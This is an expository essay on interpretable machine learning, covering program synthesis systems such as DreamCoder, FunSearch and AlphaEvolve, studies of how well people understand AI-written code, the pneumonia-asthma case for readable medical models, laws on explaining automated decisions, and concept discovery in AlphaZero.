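When a learning system writes its knowledge as a program, people can read the program that runs, whereas rules extracted from a neural network only approximate the network. Program synthesis automatically constructs a program from examples or a specification. Inductive logic programming is one form of it, and other forms produce ordinary computer code or mathematical formulas.

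*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes how a program synthesizer, like the one Microsoft Excel includes for editing text, might be given "Alan Turing" and "A.T." as an example and infer a program that turns "Grace Hopper" into "G.H." The search starts from a language of basic operations, such as taking the first letter of a word or joining two pieces of text. It tries combinations of these operations and runs each one on the examples. A program that always prints "A.T." passes the first example but fails when the user adds a second. A program that lists every name with its initials passes both, but it gets longer with each new example, while "join the first letter of each word" stays the same length. Preferring short programs therefore favours the general rule. This preference is mainly meant to handle new cases correctly, and any benefit to people reading the programs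 is a side effect.

### A library of functions

DreamCoder, built mainly at MIT, extends its own language as it learns. In one experiment it worked through 109 tasks on lists of numbers, such as sorting them, with 15 examples for each task. A neural network suggested which operations to try first. After solving some tasks, DreamCoder looks for fragments that the solutions share and adds them to a library as new functions, much as predicate invention adds new relations to a logic program. It looks for the library that minimises

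length of the library + total length of the solutions, rewritten using the library.

Suppose a fragment of 12 symbols occurs in five programs. Writing it out every time takes 60 symbols. Making it a library function takes 17, with 12 for the definition and one for each of the five calls.

It learned to sort by building up four functions, each from earlier ones:

```
filter        keep the numbers that pass a test
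maximum       (uses filter)
nth largest   (uses maximum and filter)
sort          take the nth largest, for n = 1, 2, 3, ...
```

The finished sorting program makes five function calls. Ellis and colleagues also wrote it using only DreamCoder's initial operations, which took 32 calls. They call this version "long and cryptic" and estimate that finding it by trying every possibility would take more than 10^72 years.

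They also write that programs are "richly human-interpretable" by design, but their example shows that this depends on the library. The two sorting programs use the same notation and do the same thing, but only one is easy to read.

The library's functions also made sense to the researchers. In a drawing experiment, they found routines for polygons, circles and spirals in the library. In another experiment, DreamCoder started with arithmetic and some general operations on lists, and learned 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from examples. In the process, it constructed the basic operations on vectors and a general inverse-square pattern, which it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. But people had chosen these tasks from physics revision sheets, and had long ago developed the same concepts for the same problems. On problems that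 nobody knows how to solve, the functions that shorten the programs most might be unfamiliar to people.

### Fitting equations

Symbolic regression is a form of program synthesis in which the programs are algebraic formulas. PySR, a general-purpose tool described in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023), keeps several populations of formulas. It alters and combines them at random, simplifies the algebra, and then adjusts the constants to fit the data. Cranmer also tests whether symbolic regression tools can recover equations that scientists historically found from measurements.

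DreamCoder can do this too on a small scale. Given points from the curve 2.3/(x − 2.8), it found a formula with two constants. A polynomial with five constants might also pass close to the points, so the program needs a reason to prefer the shorter formula. Ellis and colleagues used a standard statistical penalty, which amounts to maximising

log-probability of the data − (k/2) × ln n,

where k is the number of constants and n is the number of points. With 20 points, an extra constant is worth adding only if it makes the data at least √20, or about 4.5, times more probable.

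A reader can see from the fitted formula 2.3/(x − 2.8) that the value shoots up or down as x approaches 2.8, even if nobody has taken measurements there. A neural network might fit the same data points equally well without showing this.

Writing a learned model as an equation does not always make it easy to interpret, although *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression* (2022) calls learned models interpretable "if expressed as mathematical equations". One published formula for ordering jobs on a computer cluster multiplies the logarithm of one quantity by the number of machines, then adds 870 times the logarithm of another. In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) cite this formula as one that anyone can read and that supports some intuition, but is still not easy to interpret.

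### Programs evolved by a language model

Google DeepMind's FunSearch replaced random alterations with a language model that writes code. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. A person writes a function that scores any proposed solution, and a program with one part left to improve.
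2. FunSearch picks two earlier versions of that part, favouring high scores and short code, and shows them to the language model in order of score.
3. The model writes a third version.
4. A computer runs it. If it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer, FunSearch throws it away. Otherwise it stores the code with its score.

A typical search took about a million samples from the model.

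One of the problems was to find large cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points on a grid where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. No three of the points can be in a line, including lines that wrap around the edges. Mathematicians want to know the capacity, a number that describes how fast the largest cap sets grow as the number of coordinates increases. They can raise the known lower limit on the capacity by finding large "admissible sets", which are recipes for combining small cap sets into bigger ones.

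FunSearch found a program that builds an admissible set with 12 coordinates, raising the lower bound on the cap set capacity from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers read the code and noticed that it treated the coordinates as four groups of three. They checked the set and found that rotating the coordinates within any group left it unchanged. They then limited FunSearch to sets with this kind of symmetry, which made the search much smaller, and raised the bound to 2.2202. About four-fifths of the improvement came after people had read the program. The capacity could still be as high as 2.756.

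This is the best evidence in favour of writing learned knowledge as code. A program of a few lines generates all 237,984 members of the final set. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say FunSearch looks for solutions with low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that a short program can produce them. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician on the project, called its solutions "far conceptually richer than a mere list of numbers", according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026). But code can be much clearer than a list of a quarter of a million points and still be hard to understand.

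AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, can change whole files instead of a single function. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, used an early version to improve how Google assigns computing jobs to machines. A machine that runs out of memory can't take more jobs, even if much of its processor is idle. AlphaEvolve came up with this rule, rewritten here in ordinary notation:

```
c = the job's processor needs / the machine's free processor capacity
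m = the job's memory needs / the machine's free memory

score = -(c + m + m/c + c/m)
```

The rule gives each machine that can run the job a score of −(c + m + m/c + c/m), where c and m are the fractions of the machine's free processor capacity and free memory that the job needs. The machine with the highest score gets priority. A job that needs half of both resources scores −3, while one that needs half the free processor capacity but only a tenth of the free memory scores −5.8. The sum of the last two terms is smallest when c and m are equal, so they favour machines where the job would use up both resources together. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. The formula doesn't show why that helps, and a common rule for packing things into containers does the opposite, filling the fullest one first.

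Google uses the rule in all its data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of computing capacity. Novikov and colleagues say they chose it over deep reinforcement learning, which would have produced a neural network, partly for its "interpretability, debuggability, predictability, and ease of deployment". Google DeepMind (2025) calls these advantages of "human-readable code". But the rule also performed better than the network, so readability was an added benefit. Nothing in the account suggests that Google would have rejected a better rule for being unreadable.

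AlphaEvolve's users can require its programs to be simple. A separate language model can grade each program for simplicity, and AlphaEvolve can discard those that fail.

### What makes a program hard to explain

Romera-Paredes and colleagues also applied FunSearch to online bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and the aim is to use as few bins as possible. They report that FunSearch's programs "tend to be interpretable". Herrmann and Pallez tested this claim by trying to explain two of the programs.

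The first, c12, is for items of size 20 to 100 and bins of size 150. It gives each bin a score based on how much space would be left after adding the item, and the highest score wins:

| Space left | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 to 21 | between 0.90 and 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

Putting an item in an empty bin always leaves a gap of more than 21, so an empty bin scores 0.99. c12 therefore never picks a bin in the fifth row, and five of its ten tests could be removed without changing its choices. The remaining strategy is to fill a bin if the fit is very tight and otherwise leave enough room for another item. This makes sense because no item is smaller than 20, so a gap of 15 can never be filled. A specialist can work this out from the code, although the pointless distinctions between 0.95, 0.97 and 0.98 make it harder.

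The second program, c14, is only a few lines long. It starts with the formula

(b − c)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³,

where s is the size of the item, b is the space in the bin and c is the maximum capacity. It reverses the sign unless the item fits exactly, then subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list. Herrmann and Pallez could not get beyond this last step by reading the code. They had to run the program and compare its choices, item by item, with those of a standard method. They found that it usually opens a new bin if adding the item to an old one would leave less than about 20. That number doesn't appear anywhere in the code, and even this description only roughly matches what c14 does. As they point out, they could have studied a neural network in the same way.

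Both programs are in Python, a language known for being easy to read, so the difference must come from something else. It helps to look separately at the length of a program and at whether its steps correspond to concepts that the reader already has:

| Program | Length | Familiar concepts? | Easy to explain from the code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder's sorting program | 5 calls | yes | yes |
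| The same program without the library | 32 calls | only the basic operations | no |
| c12 | 11 branches | yes | yes, for a specialist |
| c14 | a few lines | no | no |

Like Beal's 48 chess rules, c14 is short but opaque, so a preference for brevity helps readers only up to a point.

Herrmann and Pallez turned what they had learned into a rule with two thresholds, one for how tight a fit must be and another for how much room to leave otherwise. With suitable thresholds, the rule used on average 0.71% fewer bins than c12 and 0.12% fewer than c14. Choosing the thresholds took a few minutes on a laptop. They concede that knowing a better method than the usual one existed may have helped them. So c14 contributed to human knowledge, but mainly through its score and behaviour.

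Evolved programs have also become longer. FunSearch's were 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve's can be hundreds of lines. AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for ways to multiply matrices, with changes that included random noise and several new penalties. The improved program found a method for 4 × 4 matrices that uses 48 multiplications instead of 49. A reader can learn from the code how the search worked, but not why 48 multiplications are enough, because the code describes the search and not the method it found.

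AlphaEvolve now has many open-source counterparts. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four other such systems. The most common edit was adjusting a numerical setting. On mathematical problems, the best program was typically 1.33 times as long as the starting program and contained 1.70 times as many numbers. About 30% of the lines added during the search were exact copies of lines deleted earlier. An evolved program can therefore accumulate numbers that nobody chose for a reason, like those in c12.

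People can also learn more general lessons from such searches. In *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2025) rebuilt FunSearch for working mathematicians and found that it sometimes learned principles that applied beyond the original problem.

### How well people understand AI-written code

Most AI-written code now comes from assistants that people use for ordinary programming. This code usually has familiar names and a conventional structure, so it should be easier to understand than c14. Several experiments have tested whether people understand it.

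Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, asked 35 students, academics and professional developers to write one short piece of code themselves and another with a language model. The researchers secretly added four errors to each piece, then gave the participants a surprise test in which they looked for those errors and for five others in a third piece they had never seen.

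| | Own code | Written with a language model | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Estimated time per error found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Marked places that were not errors | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Using the model saved about ten minutes of writing on average, and participants then spent only 30 seconds longer looking for errors. That seems worthwhile for a small task, but part of the difference may come from memory. Participants said they remembered the original code for 59% of the errors they found in their own work and 34% of those they found in code written with the model. Someone who remembers the code can notice that a plus sign has become a minus without understanding the calculation, and that advantage would probably fade within weeks.

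The last column matters more for people who review code that an AI agent wrote on its own. Even when given a description of what the code should do, participants missed a third of the errors in a single short function. However, the errors were artificial, and participants couldn't run the code, which reviewers normally do.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied whether people learn from code that an AI gives them. They gave 52 developers two tasks that required an unfamiliar Python library, and let half of them use an AI assistant that could write the complete solutions. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz on the library without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower (p = .01) and had not completed the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors and narrowest on questions about reading code. The group without AI had run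 into more errors during the tasks, which probably gave them practice at fixing errors.

Quiz scores seem to have depended on how developers used the assistant. Four who only had it write the code averaged 39%. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, and two who had it write the code and then asked questions to understand it averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the more curious developers might have done better anyway.

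In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 54 computer science students built a website for a version of noughts and crosses. Students with an agent that directly edited their code understood it less well than those with a chatbot, who wrote more of the code themselves. Novices with the agent submitted code as accurate as experts' but understood it less. Working code is therefore poor evidence that its author could repair it. In an extreme case from *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), an experiment on adding to existing software, one participant's code passed all 13 tests, but the participant scored 5 out of 13 on questions about the software.

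Access to AI doesn't always reduce learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a supervised trial with 211 people in which access to AI raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations on a later test taken without AI. Most of the gain remained a week later, and it was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain things. These results fit Shen and Tamkin's, but neither study assigned people to ask for explanations.

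### More code than anyone can read

AI now writes most of the code at leading AI laboratories. Even if every function were as clear as DreamCoder's sorting program, people would struggle to read them all. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, participants spent about four minutes on each unseen function. At that rate, a reviewer would need 34 hours to read 500 functions, which a team of agents could write in much less time. The reviewer would also have to understand how the functions work together, as they would with the 150 modules of Novacast's tax system.

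Simpler code would reduce the time needed to read each function. Students in *(Im)Paired Programming* understood their code better when the agent wrote it more simply, and the researchers suggest training agents with measures of readability. DreamCoder's method could reduce the total reading time, since a function that many programs share needs reading only once. But a developer has little reason to make an agent work this way if its code already passes the tests. Ten of Oertel and colleagues' participants admitted that they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one participant said that understanding it was a problem for later.

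## What reading a model does for oversight

A developer who skims AI-written code because it passes its tests relies on the tests to find any faults. Many builders of expert systems thought that the people in charge of a program also had to understand it. Michie and Rory Johnston put this view most strongly in their 1984 book *The Creative Computer*, which Ireson-Paine (2024) quotes at length in *The Importance of Explainability*. They warned that systems outside the human window would become "so complex and opaque that they will be impossible to control". Losing control was merely frustrating in most applications of the time, but it could lead to a major crisis once computers ran military warning systems, nuclear power stations and financial networks. Michie and Johnston wanted engineers to design systems that people could understand, instead of designing for the most economical use of machinery.

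### The steel mill

Shapiro gave the example of a Hoogovens mill that rolled hot steel into strip, where productivity fell abruptly in 1975. It was unclear how far a new, highly automated control system was responsible. A report on an 18-month study found that the operators did not fully understand the theory behind the control programs, which reinforced their habit of "standing well back" until something was very clearly going wrong. They therefore stepped in late, and the mill produced less than plants with traditional controls.

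Shapiro concluded that professionals who can't follow a system's reasoning will refuse to use it, even if they know it outperforms them. If they do use it, they may override it at the wrong moment. In a nuclear power station, that could kill people, though he added that doing without advanced automation might also lead to deaths.

The case supports a weaker conclusion than Michie and Johnston wanted. The inquiry recommended displays that would help operators predict what the mill would do and understand the automation's decisions, but it didn't ask for programs that operators could read. Shapiro, who took his account from Kopec, also gives no figure for the fall in productivity and doesn't say whether better displays reversed it.

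Bainbridge (1983) points out in *Ironies of Automation* that designers may regard plant operators as unreliable and inefficient, yet still expect them to take over in abnormal conditions. An operator who has only watched the plant run normally then has to handle the situations the designers could not automate.

The general argument for readable models assumes that people who can read a model will do so, that they will notice errors in it, that they will be able to correct those errors, and that this will catch problems that testing alone would miss. The best support for this argument is a case from American hospitals in the 1990s.

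### A rule about asthma

Researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to predict which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home, where treatment was cheaper and more comfortable. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight methods, including logistic regression, a neural network with about 600 parameters, and a program that learned if-then rules. They used the records of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals, about 11% of whom had died, training the methods on 9,847 patients and testing them on the other 4,352.

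*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule learner. The doctors on the project wanted about 99% of the patients the program called low-risk to survive. The program met this target when the researchers made it weigh a death among those patients 30 times as heavily as an unnecessary high-risk label. It then called 1,521 of the test patients low-risk, and 15 of them died.

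The program learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team took this rule to the doctors at a project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals probably admitted them immediately, sometimes straight to intensive care. This early care worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

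Judging whether the rule is a mistake requires knowing what the model is for. The rule was accurate for the patients in the records but dangerous as advice about whom to send home. Asthma patients had a low risk because hospitals treated them as high-risk, and a model that labelled them low-risk might have led hospitals to withhold that treatment. Caruana adds that an insurer estimating how many patients will survive should keep the rule, since those patients will get the usual care.

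*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that if the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the neural network had certainly found it too. The team could have repaired the network, for instance by retraining it without asthma patients, but worried that it might have learned similar patterns that nobody knew about. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment and therefore look safe to send home. The team decided to go ahead only with models it could read, such as logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could correct it by changing a single weight.

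Most of this story comes from Caruana's later accounts. Ambrosino and colleagues did not print the asthma rule. The doctors' explanation seems to have been an informed guess, and Caruana does not report that anyone checked it against treatment records.

However, the researchers had already identified the underlying weakness. Their records covered only hospital patients, so they had to assume that groups of patients that rarely died in hospital would also rarely die at home. Ambrosino and colleagues and Cooper and colleagues both stated this assumption in their papers. The asthma rule identified one group for which the assumption was probably false.

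Testing on the hospital records could not have exposed the problem with rating asthma as low risk, because the test patients came from the same hospitals and had received the same kinds of care. A low-risk prediction for someone with asthma usually turned out to be correct, and a model that rated asthma as dangerous would probably have scored worse. More test patients of the same kind would not have helped, and an experiment that randomly sent some seriously ill patients home would have been unethical.

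### Editing a graph

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on the same patients. It belongs to the same family as the Explainable Boosting Machine, but some of its terms combine two attributes:

score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + ... + g₁(age, cancer) + ...

The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts the score to a probability of death. The model has 56 terms, 46 for single attributes and ten for pairs, and a doctor can view each term as a graph.

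Suppose a patient scores −2.2 before the asthma term, which means a 10% risk of death. If the asthma graph subtracts 0.5 (a number invented for illustration), the risk falls to about 6%. A doctor who sees that the graph slopes the wrong way can delete it, which returns the risk to 10%, or redraw it to add 0.5, which raises the risk to about 15%. Neither change affects the other graphs. Each graph averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one doesn't change the model's average score for them.

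The researchers got this without giving up accuracy. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the model ranked the one who died as higher risk 85.8% of the time, compared with 84.3% for logistic regression and 84.6% for a random forest.

The graphs also showed patterns that the rule learner had missed. A history of chest pain and chronic lung disease both appeared to lower the risk of death, possibly for the same reason as asthma. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) adds heart disease and an obstructed airway to the list. The 1990s team had found one problem by reading its rules, but the neural network may have contained several others. Reading one model gives only a partial idea of what another has learned from the same data.

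In another graph, risk seemed to be the same for every heart rate between 40 and 120. The researchers found that no patient had a recorded heart rate in that range. The database stored both normal and missing values as zero, and 91% of patients had a zero.

Deciding what the corrected graph should look like is harder. Nobody had data on what happens to asthma patients with pneumonia who stay at home, so any positive value for asthma is a guess. Deleting the graph treats these patients as average, which is too optimistic if the doctors were right. Other graphs, such as the one for wheezing, may also reflect part of the asthma pattern, because each graph's shape depends on which other attributes the model includes. This may be why Caruana advises against removing the asthma column before training. The model could learn much the same thing from related columns, where it would be harder to spot.

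The age graph shows how much judgment editing requires. Risk jumps at 67 and again at 86, then falls after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. They think the drop after 100 is probably an accident of the small number of patients that old, though it could reflect unusually robust people. Caruana later removed this drop by requiring that risk never fall with age. An expert using the same editing tool could just as easily erase a pattern that is surprising but true. The researchers did not test whether doctors' edits lead to better decisions.

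### Probing instead of reading

Someone could have found the asthma problem in the neural network without reading it, by changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in a few hundred records and seeing the predicted risk fall. With 46 attributes, an analyst could test each one this way in an afternoon.

This makes the case for readable models weaker than the asthma story suggests, but doesn't eliminate it. A neural network can combine attributes in any way, and 46 attributes make 1,035 pairs and 15,180 groups of three. Asthma might lower the predicted risk only for young women with a fever, and an analyst who changed one attribute at a time and looked at the average might miss this. The additive model consists entirely of its 56 graphs, so a doctor who has looked at them all has seen everything that affects its predictions, but may still fail to recognise a problem.

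That advantage depends on someone looking at all the graphs. Caruana and colleagues also built a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. It learned from 195,901 patients with 3,956 attributes each and has more than 4,000 terms. Their paper explains its predictions for three patients, using the six graphs that added most to each patient's risk, but does not try to go through the whole model. One of these patients, with a 93% predicted chance of returning, had been admitted 19 times in the past year. Explaining a prediction this way meets the demand for an explanation of one decision, but it would not reliably reveal a mistake like the asthma rule.

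For large models, the researchers suggest sorting the terms by importance so that experts can concentrate on those near the top. One of their measures of importance is how much accuracy the model loses without the term, but a term that matters only to a small group of patients could rank low on it. Another, the largest effect a term has on any patient, would be a better guide to this kind of danger.

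### Seeing the workings and missing the mistake

The Pittsburgh researchers were looking for faults in a model before anyone relied on it. The evidence for readable models is much less encouraging when a person is using the model on one case after another.

In the four experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help, and only some saw the model's formula. The simpler version of the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. It therefore overvalued apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the researchers included one with one bedroom and three bathrooms to see whether people would notice.

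The table shows how much more closely people followed the inflated price when they could see the formula. The differences are in standard deviations, calculated here from the published test statistics.

| Experiment | People compared | Extra reliance on the wrong price |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 998 | 0.2 (p = .003) |
| 2. Prices scaled down to US levels | 598 | 0.3 (p < .001) |
| 3. People made their own estimates first | 802 | none (p = .85) |
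| 4. No warning | 397 | 0.4 (p < .001) |
| 4. Warning that the apartment was unusual | 403 | none (p = .996) |

The researchers think the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, people priced every apartment before seeing the model, and the harm disappeared. A message pointing out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms also removed it. Both remedies are easy to apply, and neither requires hiding the formula.

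The effects were modest, and the participants were online workers paid between $1 and $2.50. A surveyor who used the same formula every day might soon learn to distrust it on unusual apartments. But the formula was about as simple as a useful model can be, so its complexity is unlikely to explain the result.

The researchers had read the formula when they designed the experiments. They could see that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, so they knew what kind of apartment would make it fail. They note that an opaque model would have made this harder. Being able to read the formula thus helped the researchers find its faults, although it hindered people who were using the formula to price apartments.

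Later trials of after-the-fact explanations have not been more successful. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose why patients were struggling to breathe. They were 73.0% accurate without AI. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered this by 11.3 percentage points. When the advice came with a picture highlighting the parts of the X-ray that influenced the model, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues and in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, prose explanations did not reliably help people reject wrong answers either.

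None of these trials reproduces the conditions in Pittsburgh, where specialists discussed a learned rule at a meeting and could change the model. A fair test would plant several errors like the asthma rule in both a readable model and an opaque one with good tools for probing it, give each team of specialists one of the two models, and count the errors each team finds.

### What the law asks for

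Laws on automated decisions mostly make the mildest of the four demands, an explanation of one decision.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to the specific reasons a lender refused them credit. Under the implementing regulation, a lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. But the official commentary allows lenders to name a factor, such as length of residence, without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. A lender can therefore meet this duty with an opaque model if it can work out which factors mattered most.

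The EU Court of Justice went further in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that EU data protection law entitled the customer to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell the customer how different personal data would have changed the outcome. This standard concerns the decision made about one person, and a company could fail to meet it even after disclosing its whole model.

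The EU AI Act contains three relevant articles, all concerning systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring:

- Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This is again the demand for an explanation of one decision.
- Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. This goes a little way towards the demand to read what a model has learned, but instructions and performance figures may satisfy it.
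- Article 14 requires that human overseers be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, spot anomalies and override its output. It asks for the result that Michie and Johnston wanted without requiring a readable model.

Under the Act's original text, these articles apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit.

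None of these laws requires that a person be able to apply a model mentally or learn from it. Complying with most of them would not have exposed the asthma rule either. A patient sent home could have received an accurate explanation that people with asthma had a lower recorded risk of death, and the hospital might have kept sending such patients home.

### What oversight lost and gained

Dropping the requirement let people use more accurate models, and accuracy also protects patients. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, trained 11 models on 1,601 patients from a later study and tested them on 686 others. A neural network did best. The United States had about 4.1 million cases of pneumonia a year, so the researchers expected even slightly better predictions to significantly improve the quality and cost of care.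 They acknowledged that their particular estimates depended on assumptions that needed further study.

The later study also included patients treated at home, which addressed the weakness behind the asthma rule more directly than reading the model could. An overseer who can demand better data may gain more from it than from a readable model trained on bad data.

The accuracy lost by using a readable model varied even within the Pittsburgh project. Caruana and colleagues report that on one set of records, the neural network ranked patients correctly 86% of the time and logistic regression only 77%. On the 14,199 hospital patients, the eight methods' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. Cooper and colleagues calculated in 1997 that showing a real difference between another method and logistic regression would typically take hundreds of thousands of patients. Requiring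 a readable model for the hospital patients would have sacrificed very little accuracy and kept open the possibility of finding the asthma problem.

Overseers lost a way to find errors that the test data share with the training data. They can recover part of it by probing an opaque model, but only if they think of the right question first, and nobody in Pittsburgh had thought to ask whether asthma lowered the risk from pneumonia. The additive model later showed that much of this loss was avoidable for tables with meaningful columns. For images and language, no readable model was comparably accurate, so keeping the requirement would have meant doing without the systems.

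The emphasis on accuracy gave overseers the habit of testing models on cases the models had not learned from. Shapiro's chess decision trees benefited from both testing and reading. Checking them against a complete table of answers exposed their last errors, and people could correct those errors quickly because the trees were readable.

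## Knowledge beyond the experts: teaching it or only checking it

Shapiro's chess trees were easy to correct partly because chess players had named the concepts in them. Michalski's comprehensibility postulate also relied on experts, since it required learned descriptions to resemble those an expert would write. That standard gives no guidance when a program finds something no expert would write.

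Most early learning programs avoided the problem because they learned from decisions that specialists already made well, such as diagnoses of soybean diseases. Thompson's endgame table, whose moves bewildered chess masters, was an exception.

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess without human examples, entirely by playing against itself, and became stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that its neural network nevertheless encodes many human chess concepts. But experts' terms may cover only part of what such networks use. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, the first stages of its calculation, but with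 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength.

People can try to learn such unfamiliar knowledge from the program, or check that its results are correct and use them without learning why.

### Looking for new concepts in AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach people what AlphaZero had learned. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that plays out possible moves and replies. For each position, a layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called activations. The researchers treat a concept as a list of weights, one for each activation. The sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, measures how strongly the concept is present.

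They first looked for signs that AlphaZero's games contain anything that human games lack. They ran positions from both kinds of game through the network and counted the independent patterns of activation. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 patterns and grandmasters' games produced 7,857. Another late layer showed a similar difference, but two layers in between showed almost none. Much of the method consists of filters, because a new pattern may not be useful.

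The search for a concept starts from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagree about the best move. AlphaZero probably learned whatever makes the difference there late in its training. The researchers then compare the line of play that AlphaZero prefers with lines that its search rejected, and look for the weights v that minimise

|v₁| + |v₂| + ..., subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every move t,

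where z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the activations after t moves of the preferred line and of a rejected one. The concept's score must therefore be at least as high all the way along the preferred line. If the purpose of the plan is to avoid something, they reverse the inequality. Minimising the sum pushes most weights to zero, so the concept depends on relatively few activations. A list of nothing but zeros would satisfy the conditions trivially, so the method has to exclude it.

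Next the researchers find other positions in which the same weights satisfy the same conditions, and use these as examples of the concept. To see whether the concept can be taught, they train an early version of AlphaZero on some of the examples and test it on the rest. Before training, this student must choose the same move as the finished program on fewer than 20% of the examples. They compare its progress with that of a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

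The last filter tests for novelty. The researchers try to reconstruct a concept's weights from the main patterns in AlphaZero's games, and then from the same number of patterns in human games. They keep the concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always give the closer match. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. But the filter only compares games, so it may keep an idea that grandmasters already know but that rarely comes up in their games.

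### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took a test in three phases. They first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

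| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on a different square, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn, before retreating to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn move leaves Black's king more exposed, so White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who trained on this concept solved none of four puzzles on it beforehand and two of four afterwards.

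Another example of the same concept is a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues concede that the link between the two puzzles may not be clear. They describe the concept roughly as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for strategic ends, a description broad enough to fit a lot of good chess. In his highest grade of learning, Michie assumed that a program would state what it had learned and that people would study the statement. AlphaZero's examples may have taught people something that nobody can yet put into words. That is useful to a player, but it gives an overseer little to check or dispute.

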